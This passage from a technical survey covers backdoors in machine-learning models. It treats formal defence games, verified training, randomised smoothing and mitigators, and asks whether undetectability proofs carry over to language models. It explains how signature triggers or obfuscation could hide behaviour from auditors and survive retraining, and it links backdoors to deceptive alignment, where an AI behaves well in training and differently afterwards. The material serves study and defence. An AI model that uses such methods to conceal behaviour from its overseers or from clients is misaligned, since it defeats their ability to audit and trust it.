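3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender has to say which.

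The defender has the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D. The attacker knows the defender's strategy.

Defence would be impossible if the attacker chose the trigger, because they could take two functions that disagree on a single input and call either one clean, leaving the defender no way to tell which was backdoored. The attacker must also choose f before learning the trigger x\*. Otherwise, they could start with a function that behaves oddly at x\* and make f\* by removing the oddity.

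The random trigger also means that the game does not cover the signature backdoor, because a random application practically never contains a valid signature. The game fits an attacker who must change the model's answer for a randomly chosen person, such as one taxpayer, without altering that person's return.

### VC dimension and the voting defence

How well an unlimited defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class F. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning yes or no to each input, some function in the class gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of rules "approve if income exceeds t" has VC dimension 1. For any single income, some rule in the class approves it and another refuses it, but no rule approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher.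 The class of rules "approve if income lies between a and b" has VC dimension 2.

For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts it between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or one half if that is larger. If d is 1,000 and the backdoored function differs from the clean one on one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5 percent of the time and at most about 99.95 percent.

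With these numbers, the winning strategy works as follows:

1. Draw about 200,000 inputs from D and label them with the delivered function.
2. Use these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input. A classical prediction method does this with an error rate of at most d/200,000, or 0.5 percent, if the labels come from the clean function.
3. Repeat with fresh examples many times and take a majority vote. Flag the input if the vote disagrees with the delivered function.

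Each batch of 200,000 inputs has at most about a one in five chance of including one on which the two functions differ. So at least about four in five batches contain only clean labels, even when the delivered function has a backdoor. The vote therefore gives the clean function's output, which at the trigger is the opposite of the backdoored function's output.

The attacker's best reply is to spread D over a set of inputs that the class shatters. Every combination of answers on that set is possible, so the defender cannot infer the right answer at x\* from the answers at the other inputs.

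This defender, unlike Kaneko's, needs no known triggers, because it learns the model's normal behaviour rather than the trigger rule. But the guarantees are weak for large networks. ARC notes in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with 7 billion parameters, the lower bound exceeds one half only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 200 billion. Kaneko also uses the VC dimension to derive a general bound on the number of examples the defender needs, which is hundreds of billions for a network of this size. The lemma's comparison with the attacker's sample is far more useful.

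### Efficient defence and efficient learning

The classical prediction method takes exponential time, so an efficient defender needs a different one. A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if one efficient algorithm can learn every function in it. Whatever distribution the inputs come from, the algorithm must use random labelled examples to find a rule that is wrong on at most a chosen fraction of inputs, with at most a chosen probability of failure. Its running time may grow only polynomially with the input length and the inverses of these two limits.

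Using such an algorithm in the voting strategy gives the paper's second theorem, that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender can reach any chosen confidence in polynomial time, as long as ε is below a certain inverse polynomial.

In practice the defence works only as well as the learner. If the bank retrains its loan classifier several times and the majority vote of the retrained classifiers matches Snoogle's version on 95 percent of ordinary applications, the bank will wrongly flag the other 5 percent.

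Some classes of functions can also be defended even though they cannot be learned efficiently. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are all random. These functions cannot be learned efficiently from examples, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f\* that nearly matches f. Christiano and colleagues prove this in an idealised model in which everyone can consult the same random function, and conjecture that pseudorandom functions would also work.

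### Circuits that defeat every efficient defender

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, which has a secret key K and outputs that look random. The attacker can also make a punctured key that computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input and gives no efficient way to guess the output there.

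The argument compares three obfuscated circuits:

1. the clean circuit, which contains K and computes the function;
2. a circuit that contains the key punctured at x\*, with the correct answer for x\* written in separately;
3. the backdoored circuit, which is the same as the second but with the opposite answer written in.

The first two circuits give the same output on every input, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The second and third differ in one hardcoded bit, and anyone who holds only the punctured key cannot tell the correct bit from a random one. So no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with the complete circuit and the trigger. The backdoor changes the answer on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

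The auditor of the previous section's obfuscated networks never sees a trigger, but here even having one does not help. This requires the clean function itself to look random. If the defender could predict the clean answer at x\* from other examples, as with a sensible loan classifier, the flipped answer would stand out. The theorem therefore rules out a single defence that works for every circuit, but it does not rule out a defence for the kinds of functions that people train.

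### Decision trees

The last theorem concerns decision trees, for which defence takes far less work than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If the path to a leaf tests k different bits, a uniformly random input reaches that leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ. In Christiano and colleagues' defence, the defender runs the delivered tree once, on the suspicious input, and flags the input if its leaf is unusually deep.

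For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target of 99 percent confidence, the defender flags leaves at depth 17 or more. A random input has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching any particular flagged leaf and less than a 1 percent chance of reaching any of them, so false alarms are rare.

A backdoored tree can seldom avoid detection. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the clean tree and at depth b in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves, which is at least a 2^(−(a+b)) fraction of all inputs. If the trees may disagree on at most one input in ten billion, a + b must be at least 34. For a randomly chosen trigger, a is almost always 16 or less, so b is at least 18 and the defender flags the trigger.

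This defence examines how the tree reached its answer and uses no examples, whereas any learner needs many. Christiano and colleagues call such methods mechanistic. The proof requires uniformly distributed inputs, and the idea does not carry over easily to other classes. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor at a single input, yet on random data every gate still receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. A defender looking for gates in an unusual state would find none. It is not known whether circuits of logarithmic depth, which are equivalent to polynomial-size formulas, have an efficient defence.

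ARC is interested in the game because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training and differently once it finds signs that training is over. The training process corresponds to the attacker, and those signs to the trigger. ARC doubts that the voting defence would work against deceptive alignment, because the trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning instead of chance, and retraining might reproduce the same behaviour. It considers mechanistic defences more promising, though few examples exist.

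### Channels for planting a backdoor

Kaneko classifies backdoors by the channel through which information about the trigger rule reaches the model. One channel, training inputs that the attacker optimises using the secret, remains largely unexplored. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues used gradients to craft training texts that taught a language model secret responses to secret prompts without including that behaviour in the training data. The lemma does not cover this method, but Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used it to obtain cryptographic hardness. The table lists the other channels, and its entry on circuits in transformers refers to the 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues.

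| Channel | Examples | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | Mislabelled fine-tuning data | Possibly the backdoor's presence, but not the trigger rule from a defender with as many representative labelled examples as the attacker used |
| Training randomness | Pancake vectors; the planted vector in a compressing first layer | The backdoor's presence, from efficient auditors with the weights (pancakes) or, up to a small advantage, from unlimited ones (planted vector) |
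| Weights or added code | Signature verifier; sparse direction under added noise; cryptographic circuits in transformers | Presence from auditors who only query (verifier); presence from efficient auditors with the weights, if noised models are the reference (sparse direction); working triggers, but not presence (circuits) |
| Choice of function, followed by obfuscation | Dormant branch in an obfuscated network; punctured pseudorandom function | Presence from efficient auditors with the whole program (dormant branch); even whether a given input is the trigger (punctured function) |

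## Defences that do not require detection

A client who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still limit what the trainer does or treat every model as if it had one. The bank can apply these defences while Snoogle trains the classifier, after Snoogle delivers it, and each time an application arrives.

### Verified training and honest random numbers

In verified training, Snoogle delivers the classifier with a cryptographic proof that it is the output of the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Snoogle could not produce such a proof for a classifier with a signature verifier attached, or for one whose weights it had edited afterwards. The pancake backdoor would still pass, as explained earlier, unless the proof also covers the random numbers. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this:

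- The client supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them with a coin-flipping protocol.

The simplest option for the bank is to send Snoogle a short random seed, which both sides expand into the full list of random numbers with the same public generator. If the bank sent the full list instead, it could plant its own backdoor, which would matter to anyone else who used the classifier.

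Coin-flipping removes the need to trust any one party. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit. The result is random if at least one server chose its string at random, because the others had to commit before seeing that string. A server's operator who dislikes the result can still withhold its string, so the protocol needs a rule for that case.

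Other proposals take the seed from a source the trainer does not choose. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), compute the seed from the training data, and the seed then fixes both the initial weights and the order of the examples. They warn that statistical checks on the initial weights are too loose to stop an attacker. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the latest block of a public blockchain.

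A trainer who controls the data could try many slightly different datasets and keep the one whose seed suits them best. This would not produce pancakes, because 1,200 honestly sampled vectors would practically never all match one key.

Even with an agreed seed, different hardware can produce different random numbers. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh compared five types of graphics processor. Given the same seed, a standard PyTorch function returned identical lists on all five up to 40,960 entries, but at 40,961 the output of an older processor differed from the rest. An auditor who repeats the training on different hardware may therefore find a mismatch even when the trainer did nothing wrong.

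### What proofs of training cost

To prove that a training step was performed correctly, the trainer rewrites the step as equations over a finite field and shows that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compile the costs of recent systems. Kaizen and ZKAudit, both from 2024, prove full training iterations on image classifiers. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cover only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a language model and leaves the original weights fixed.

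| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training iteration | 3.5 million | 328 s |
| Kaizen | One training iteration | 10.1 million | 882 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 s |

A VeriLoRA proof takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step it verifies. At these rates, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks with VeriLoRA and two to four days with the other LoRA system. A bank could accept that delay for a valuable model. But these proofs do not check the original language model, so they do not protect against a backdoor already in it.

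Liang and colleagues think that proving every training step of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang seem to disagree, judging by the title of their June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

Liang and colleagues describe a proof that requires less computation. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. They estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, regardless of how long training took. This is a cryptographic version of the bank's accuracy test, which a backdoored model passes.

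The proofs also apply to a rounded version of the computation, because they use finite fields, which don't contain ordinary fractions. The client and trainer must therefore agree on the rounded algorithm and use the rounded model. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) constructed proofs in which both sides compute approximately but the guarantee concerns the exact answer. This result is so far theoretical.

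### Cheaper checks

Spot checks require far less computation than a full proof. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma have the trainer record a short fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, and the system repeats a random sample of steps to check that the fingerprints match. The verifier supplies the initial weights to prevent the trainer from planting a backdoor in them. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the method increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

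The guarantee depends on how many steps the trainer falsifies. If the system repeats 1 percent of steps, a trainer who falsifies 500 of them has about a 0.7 percent chance of escaping, but one who falsifies a single step has a 99 percent chance. Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run in their tests on training data, as a poisoner might. A trainer who edits the weights directly could tamper in one step. The practical version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter it.

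A client can also hire two trainers and compare their results. If they disagree, a referee using *Verde* (2025) finds the first training step where their records differ, then the first differing operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. This requires one honest trainer and at least twice the computation. Trusted hardware is faster, but as Xia and colleagues note, the client must trust the chip's manufacturer.

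All these methods verify that the trainer followed a specification. A bank that hired Snoogle for its expertise cannot write that specification, and a proof that Snoogle faithfully ran an algorithm of its own choosing would give the bank little assurance. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case open. Verified training also does not protect against poisoned examples in the agreed data or weaknesses that the agreed algorithm produces by itself.

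### Why further training may change nothing

The bank could instead try to disrupt any backdoor by training the delivered classifier a little more on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this cannot work in general, because a trainer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same output on every input but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it.

N′ consists of three copies of N side by side, followed by a unit that outputs their majority vote. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the output would respond if that weight alone changed slightly. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit is equally insensitive. It outputs 1 if

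v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the copies' outputs. These are always all 0 or all 1, so moving the threshold anywhere between 0 and 3 makes no difference. Every derivative is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves all the weights where they are.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, partly because its proof uses hard threshold units. Most small changes to these units' weights leave their outputs unchanged, so gradient descent would do little to such a network even without the copies. The theorem also covers only objectives that depend on the network's outputs. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the output. If it shrinks the voting unit's three coefficients but not its threshold, the unit can never output 1 once the coefficients fall below ½. At a shrinkage of one part in 100,000 per step, this takes about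 69,000 steps. Methods that change many weights at once, such as adding noise to all of them, can also affect all three copies together.

The rewrite is also easy to notice. An auditor would find three identical blocks of weights. The trainer could disguise this by reordering the units within each copy, but the network would still be three times the necessary size. Even a client who only tried to fine-tune it would notice that the error never changed.

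The signature backdoor resists further training without becoming detectable in this way. On any input without a valid signature, the verifier's last unit receives a negative number and outputs zero, and it still outputs zero after a small change to any of the verifier's weights. The derivatives with respect to those weights are therefore zero on all the data the bank can collect, while the rest of the classifier trains normally.

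Nobody has proved that the white-box backdoors survive further training. The pancake backdoor survives any retraining of the output weights, but training the first layer as well could destroy it. In the earlier example, with 10,000 coordinates and a key of length 6.3, each vector gᵢ has length about 100. If training moved gᵢ by 4 in a random direction, its inner product with the key would typically shift by about a quarter, enough to turn a reliable flip into a near-random change. A 4 percent change in the weights might therefore destroy the backdoor, although real training does not move weights in random directions. For the sparse backdoors in trained image classifiers, experiments with further training gave mixed results, as described earlier.

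### Randomised smoothing

The bank can also leave the classifier alone and change how it uses it. In randomised smoothing, it adds random noise to each application many times, runs the classifier on all the noisy copies, and averages the answers. If h gives answers between −1 and 1, the smoothed version is

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t),

where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. About 1,060 copies are enough to estimate this average to within 0.1 with 99 percent confidence. An error of at most 0.01 requires about 106,000.

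Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any two inputs x and x′,

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

This holds for every h, including one that an attacker designed, because noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. (One step of the published proof omits a term, but computing the overlap directly gives the same bound with about 0.80 in place of e√2, which is 3.84. The figures below use 0.80.)

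Smoothing can also make the network less accurate. Suppose that inputs are spread uniformly over some region and that the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance. The average error then rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 1, the average error can rise by 0.2, and the guarantee limits the change in the answer to ¼ only if the trigger moves the input by less than about 0.31. If the inputs are bits, flipping one moves the input by 1, which is too far for that guarantee. Under the paper's rule for choosing L and σ, with the same limit on error, the guarantee would start to cover a single flip at around a million coordinates. The bank can measure the actual loss of accuracy on its own data, and it may be smaller than the bound.

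The pancake backdoor illustrates the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Adding its key flips the classifier's answer on practically every input, including the noisy copies, so h̃(x + bk) = −h̃(x) for any σ. Smoothing can keep these two values close together only by pushing both towards zero. With σ = 20 and a key of length 6.3, both must be within 0.13 of zero. The trigger still works if the bank approves every application with a positive average, and treating averages this close to zero as undecided would leave every application undecided.

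The bank also has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and a trainer who knows σ can plan for it. The original signature backdoor is fragile because one wrong bit invalidates the signature, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes make it sturdier. For example, the trainer could hide a 128-bit message and its 512-bit signature in an image and repeat every bit 15 times, using 9,600 of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224-by-224-pixel image. If noise flips each bit with 10 percent probability, a majority vote recovers all 640 bits about 98 percent of the time. The sturdier trigger is also easier to reuse, because a customer could copy the marked values into another image.

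Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) identify a more basic problem. Smoothing evaluates the classifier only near the input, so a trainer who wants to favour one taxpayer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of that person's return. The average is then smooth but wrong, and the accuracy test does not detect the corruption because almost no other returns fall in that neighbourhood. Smoothing also needs noise that has not been tampered with. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack on smoothing that changes one bit in every 64 produced by the random number generator.

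### Oblivious defence

The 2024 paper, which appeared at the STOC conference in 2025, avoids the problem by consulting the classifier at random inputs far from the suspicious one. The idea comes from random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s for correcting programs that are right on most inputs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 37 + 58, the user picks a random number, say 81, and asks for

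37 + 81 = 18, 58 − 81 = 77, 18 + 77 = 95 (mod 100).

All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user does not need to find out where the program goes wrong.

To apply this to backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues define a mitigator, a procedure that can query the delivered model and may also use fresh labelled examples. A mitigator is secure if its output is nearly the same for every sufficiently accurate model the trainer could deliver, so that the trainer can influence the result only within a stated tolerance. The client can verify the model's accuracy with a modest number of examples, so security depends only on the assumption that the true answers have a certain mathematical structure. The trainer may choose the triggered input, which is drawn at random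 in the game of Christiano and colleagues.

The strongest guarantee covers Fourier-heavy functions. These take strings of +1s and −1s, and one can write any function of such strings as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the entries. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in size. The mitigator works in two steps:

1. It queries the delivered model to find all parities with large weights. An accurate model must contain every parity in the true function, whatever else the trainer has done to it.
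2. It estimates the weights of those parities from the client's own labelled examples.

The client uses the delivered model only to decide where to look, and the resulting function is statistically almost independent of that model. The theorem assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed and that the delivered model's error is of order τ² or less. For example, decision trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits are τ-heavy with τ about 0.002, so the model can be wrong on at most a few inputs in a million, ignoring constants. For trees whose depth grows like log n, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, while the known method of learning them from random examples takes time of about n^(log n).

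### A worked example for a linear function

For linear functions, the mitigator corrects one answer at a time and needs no labelled examples. Suppose the true score of an application with two fields is

h(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂,

with both fields between −1 and 1. The applicant's fields are x\* = (0.2, 0.4), so the true score is 2.6, but a backdoor makes the delivered model return 9. The bank does not know h and proceeds as follows:

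1. It draws a random point, say x = (0.5, −0.2), and asks the model for its score, which is 1.4.
2. It draws another point on the line from x\* through x, say x′ = (0.8, −0.8), and gets 0.2.
3. It extrapolates back to x\*. Since x lies halfway between x\* and x′, the score at x\* must be 2 × 1.4 − 0.2 = 2.6.
4. It repeats this with new points and takes the median.

The bank chooses x and x′ so that each is uniformly distributed over all possible applications, and it never asks for the score of x\* itself. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of applications, each pair has at most a 2 percent chance of including a wrong score, wherever the trainer put the errors. With 25 pairs, the chance that most include a wrong score is less than 1 in 10¹⁵.

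Small errors are a greater problem than backdoors. If the two scores above were wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the result would be wrong by 0.03. With n fields, errors grow by a factor of order n. This is because random points in many dimensions lie near the boundary, so x and x′ are close together compared with their distance from x\*. For n = 1,000, the theorem guarantees a result within 0.1 only if the delivered model is accurate to 0.000005 on nearly all inputs. The trainer can also choose where the result falls within that tolerance.

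A refined version uses labelled examples to remove this bias, if the noise in the true labels is not malicious. Ignoring constants, it reduces the magnification to about n^0.9, which is 500 here instead of 1,000.

For polynomials of degree k, the bank queries k + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. The magnification is then of order (nk²)^k, or about 7 × 10¹¹ for a cubic in 1,000 variables. Goldwasser and colleagues show that growth as n to a power proportional to k is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

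The mitigators only need to query the model, so they work against backdoors built from signature verifiers, pancakes or obfuscated networks. But the functions they work for are already fairly easy to learn. If a bank's true scores were linear in five fields, it could fit its own model to a few dozen past loans without needing Snoogle to train one.

### Why this does not extend to language

Goldwasser and colleagues show that no mitigator can be secure for every distribution of inputs and answers, and they know of no general condition that identifies the distributions for which a secure one exists. All their constructions need a rule that determines the right answer at one input from the right answers at other, random inputs. The methods that correct one answer at a time also need a way to draw related inputs that each look ordinary.

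No such rule is known for language. Correct replies to a thousand random prompts do not determine the correct reply to a question about a particular contract, and ordinary text is far from uniformly distributed over a convex region or over all bit strings. Paraphrases of a prompt have the same correct answer, but because they share a subject, a trainer can corrupt the replies to all of them, as with smoothing. A user could apply the addition trick to a language model that does sums, but only because modular addition has a structure that the rest of language seems to lack.

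## Whether the theorems apply to trained language models

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from their constructions that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", so anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. This conclusion seems to extend to language models. Suppose the bank replaces its loan classifier with a language model that reads applications and writes the decision letters. The new model is also a neural network, Snoogle still controls the training, and the bank still sees only the result. If a trainer can hide a backdoor from people who read every weight, it seems that reading the weights can never show that this model is free of backdoors either.

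That follows only if the proofs carry over to the way people build, train and use language models. Whether they do depends on the architecture, what counts as a clean model, whether a trigger can consist of words, and how much a hidden mechanism can do. It also matters whether such a backdoor needs a dishonest trainer, and what an asymptotic theorem implies about a model of fixed size.

### Architecture

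Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes the embeddings through dozens of layers that combine them. Training starts from random weights and normally adjusts all of them.

No complete white-box construction covers a trained language model. The pancake and planted-vector backdoors need a random first layer that training never changes. The sparse-direction backdoor for image classifiers starts from fully trained weights, but its proof compares only models with added noise. Obfuscation can start from a network of any architecture, but it produces a network of simulated logic gates.

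However, the part of the pancake proof showing that the tampering is undetectable does carry over. Suppose Snoogle's honest procedure draws some of a transformer's initial weights from a Gaussian distribution, and Snoogle secretly draws them from the pancake distribution instead. The reduction treats everything after that draw as a procedure anyone can run, so it works for a full transformer training run just as it does for fitting a few output weights. No efficient auditor could tell the finished model from an honest one. But nobody has shown that the key would still have any effect after training has changed the rigged weights.

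Choudhary and colleagues expect the sparse-direction method to work on any architecture that ends in fully connected layers, as long as the attacker can find a trigger that activates the secret direction. A transformer ends in one such layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. If the layer has 4,096 inputs, the secret direction has 64 nonzero entries, and the hardness results require more than 64², or 4,096, altered columns. A language model's final layer may have 100,000 columns, one for each token, which is enough to meet this requirement. The tested image classifiers had too few columns for the hardness results to apply, with only 10 or 43 in their final layers, one for each class.

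But with that many columns, the hidden signal has to be very weak. For 4,096 columns, the theorem requires θ, the ratio of the signal's variance to the noise's, to be much smaller than about 2.9. Even if a trigger aligned the layer's whole input with the secret direction, the signal would typically move a token's score less than 1.7 times as far as the noise does. With all 100,000 columns altered, that limit falls to about 0.76 times. The noise must be too weak to change the model's answers, so a signal of similar strength would seldom change them either. A trigger could compensate by making the layer's input much larger, but most transformers rescale that input to a standard length. The formula is asymptotic, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that it would be hard to build a backdoor in a language model that both works and meets the theorem's conditions.

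### What counts as a clean language model

For a language model, the honest procedure Train in the definition of undetectability would include collecting the data, pretraining, fine-tuning on human feedback, and the developers' many decisions. No one can write down the resulting distribution of models. Eggen and colleagues think that a proof for ordinary trained networks would probably need such a description, which remains an open problem.

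The formal definition requires only a procedure that produces samples from the distribution, not a formula for it. An efficient auditor in the theorems may run Train as many times as they like and study the results. A real auditor usually cannot repeat the training of a large language model even once. In this respect, the auditor in the theorems is much stronger than one the bank can hire.

Without a reference distribution, "undetectable" has no exact meaning, so an attacker cannot prove that a backdoor is undetectable. An auditor, in turn, cannot call a pattern in the weights suspicious without knowing how often it occurs in honest models. A direction with unusually high variance, for example, may simply be something the network has learned. In a one-off inspection, the missing reference mostly helps the attacker, who doesn't need a proof as long as nobody notices the backdoor.

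The exception is a model fine-tuned from a public one, because honest fine-tunes of the same public model can serve as a rough reference.

Choudhary and colleagues' substitute, the original model with added noise, suits language models less well than image classifiers. It counts as clean because it gives nearly the same answers as the original. For the image classifiers, the two agreed on 97.17 to 99.97 percent of test images. But a language model chooses one token at a time, often between nearly equal candidates, and each choice affects the next. If the two models agreed on 99.97 percent of tokens, about 74 percent of 1,000-token answers would match in full, and at 97.17 percent practically none would. The altered answers might all be harmless, but the auditor could no longer infer this by arguing that the two models compute the same function.

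### Triggers made of tokens

Someone who writes a prompt picks tokens from a fixed list and cannot shift their embeddings in a chosen direction. This rules out the pancake trigger, because adding the key to a token's embedding almost certainly gives a vector that is not the embedding of any token. The sparse-direction trigger has the same problem, although an attacker could search for tokens that happen to push the model's internal state in the right direction. The search might find none, but it would not weaken the proof of undetectability, which concerns only the weights.

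The planted vector construction needs inputs made of whole numbers, and every entry must be able to go up or down by one. The first requirement seems to make it better suited to text, which Bogdanov and colleagues mention as an example of data that is already discrete. But the standard encoding of text does not meet the second. It writes each token as a list with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else, so replacing one token with another changes only two entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the key would change all 50,000 entries in each list, and the result would not correspond to any text.

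The signature backdoor still works on text because cryptography already works on discrete symbols. A 512-bit signature fits into 31 tokens if the attacker can use a vocabulary of 100,000, or into 52 words from a list of 1,024 harmless ones. A loan officer would notice 52 unrelated words in an application, but random-looking strings are common in the code, logs and web pages that a language model processes, often with no person reading along.

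The cryptographic circuits that Draguns and colleagues built into transformers also take tokens as input. An auditor with the weights can also skip the tokens and feed arbitrary numbers into the first layer. Such inputs broke the simple ReLU circuits described earlier, so a circuit that is safe against every possible prompt may still need protection against non-token inputs.

The dormant branch in an obfuscated language model also still works if the seed can be hidden in a prompt, which Kalavasis and colleagues assume is possible. Continuous triggers could also work in models that accept images as well as text, because pixel values can change by small amounts, but none of these proofs covers such a model.

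### From a forced answer to a different behaviour

Most of the proofs concern a narrow effect, such as flipping an answer, forcing the model to output one class, or making two different inputs produce nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question.

A backdoor in the bank's language model could do far more damage. The model might apply the lending rules correctly for years and then, when triggered, write a persuasive case for a fraudulent loan. Forcing a single token could start something like this, because a language model continues its own text, and a letter that begins with "Approved" will probably go on to give reasons. But none of the theorems about forced answers covers the text after the first token.

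Two constructions cover complex behaviour. In the obfuscated language model, the trigger switches control to a second model that the trainer chose. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of manipulating ticket prices through an airline's chatbot.

The signature backdoor extends in the same way. In the published version, the verifier releases a single answer bit when it accepts a signature, but the proof does not depend on what happens after acceptance. Snoogle could instead have a valid signature activate a second language model. The honest and backdoored systems would respond identically until somebody submitted a valid signature, so an auditor limited to queries would have to forge one to detect the backdoor.

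A trainer can provably hide complex behaviour in any language model from someone who can query it but not read its weights, assuming only that one-way functions exist. There is also a proof that the behaviour can be hidden from someone who reads the weights, but it covers only obfuscated models, not models with ordinary weights.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

The theorems compare a dishonest trainer with an honest one. If honest training produced a dangerous trigger by accident, the resulting model would still be a sample from Train, and an auditor who answered "clean" would be right by definition. The theorems therefore cannot show that such a trigger is undetectable, and they give no evidence that it is absent.

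Ordinary networks already contain some of the ingredients of a backdoor. The honest models that Bogdanov and colleagues study have collisions that no efficient algorithm can find, if the lattice assumption holds, and ordinary classifiers have directions that an attacker can exploit. But when these features arise by accident, nobody has the key. A collision that nobody can find is harmless in practice, because the chance of hitting it by luck is negligible.

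It is also hard to see how training alone could build a cryptographic lock. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that cryptographic functions nearly always come from careful design, and that small changes in implementation can destroy their security. They regard the random compressing matrix as a remarkable exception, but its hardness comes from the random draw, not from anything the network learns. Kaneko's lemma gives another reason for doubt, since it implies that training on labelled examples cannot install a rule that is infeasible to learn from such examples. But the lemma covers only a rule that somebody fixes in advance and that influences training only through the labels. An accidental rule might depend on the initial random weights, so the lemma does not quite settle the matter.

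A backdoor that arose by accident would more plausibly involve no cryptography. A language model might learn to behave differently when it detects some situation, such as the end of training, as in the deceptive alignment mentioned earlier. No secret key would protect such a trigger, because the model would detect the situation from features it had learned. The trigger could still be very difficult to find, but the white-box theorems give no reason to think that finding it is impossible.

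In the proofs, the dishonest trainer can be any efficient algorithm, so the theorems would also apply to an AI system that trained another and tampered with it.

### Guarantees at a fixed size

The theorems describe what happens as a model or a key grows, so by themselves they do not rule out a fast and reliable auditor for a model the size of the bank's.

The reductions turn an auditor who can detect the backdoor into a solver for the underlying problem, with the same or a comparable advantage and a known amount of extra work. Detecting the backdoor is therefore about as hard as solving that problem at the size the trainer uses. A backdoor based on Ed25519 signatures would be well protected, since the best known attacks on Ed25519 need about 2¹²⁸ operations. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the inputs must have more coordinates, or at least more bits, than the security parameter. A prompt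 of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 16,600 bits, which is more than enough.

If the pancakes are in a transformer's initial weights, the solver has to train the model before handing it to the auditor, so the extra work is the entire training run. If training takes 10²⁵ operations, or about 2⁸³, the solver needs at least that many too. A successful auditor would contradict the hardness assumption only if the pancake problem needs more than 2⁸³ operations at the chosen size. The trainer would therefore need a key large enough that attacking it takes far more computation than training the model did.

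The theorem about sparse directions gives no assurance at any fixed size. Choudhary and colleagues use the width of the fully connected layers as their security parameter, not the total number of parameters, and a language model with 70 billion parameters might have layers only 8,192 wide. The planted clique conjecture does not specify how fast the auditor's advantage shrinks as width grows, so at any given width an auditor could be right every time without contradicting the theorem.

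Bogdanov and colleagues give a formula for the advantage that omits constants and a logarithmic factor. For a frozen layer that compresses 100,000 inputs to 4,096, the formula gives about 0.2.

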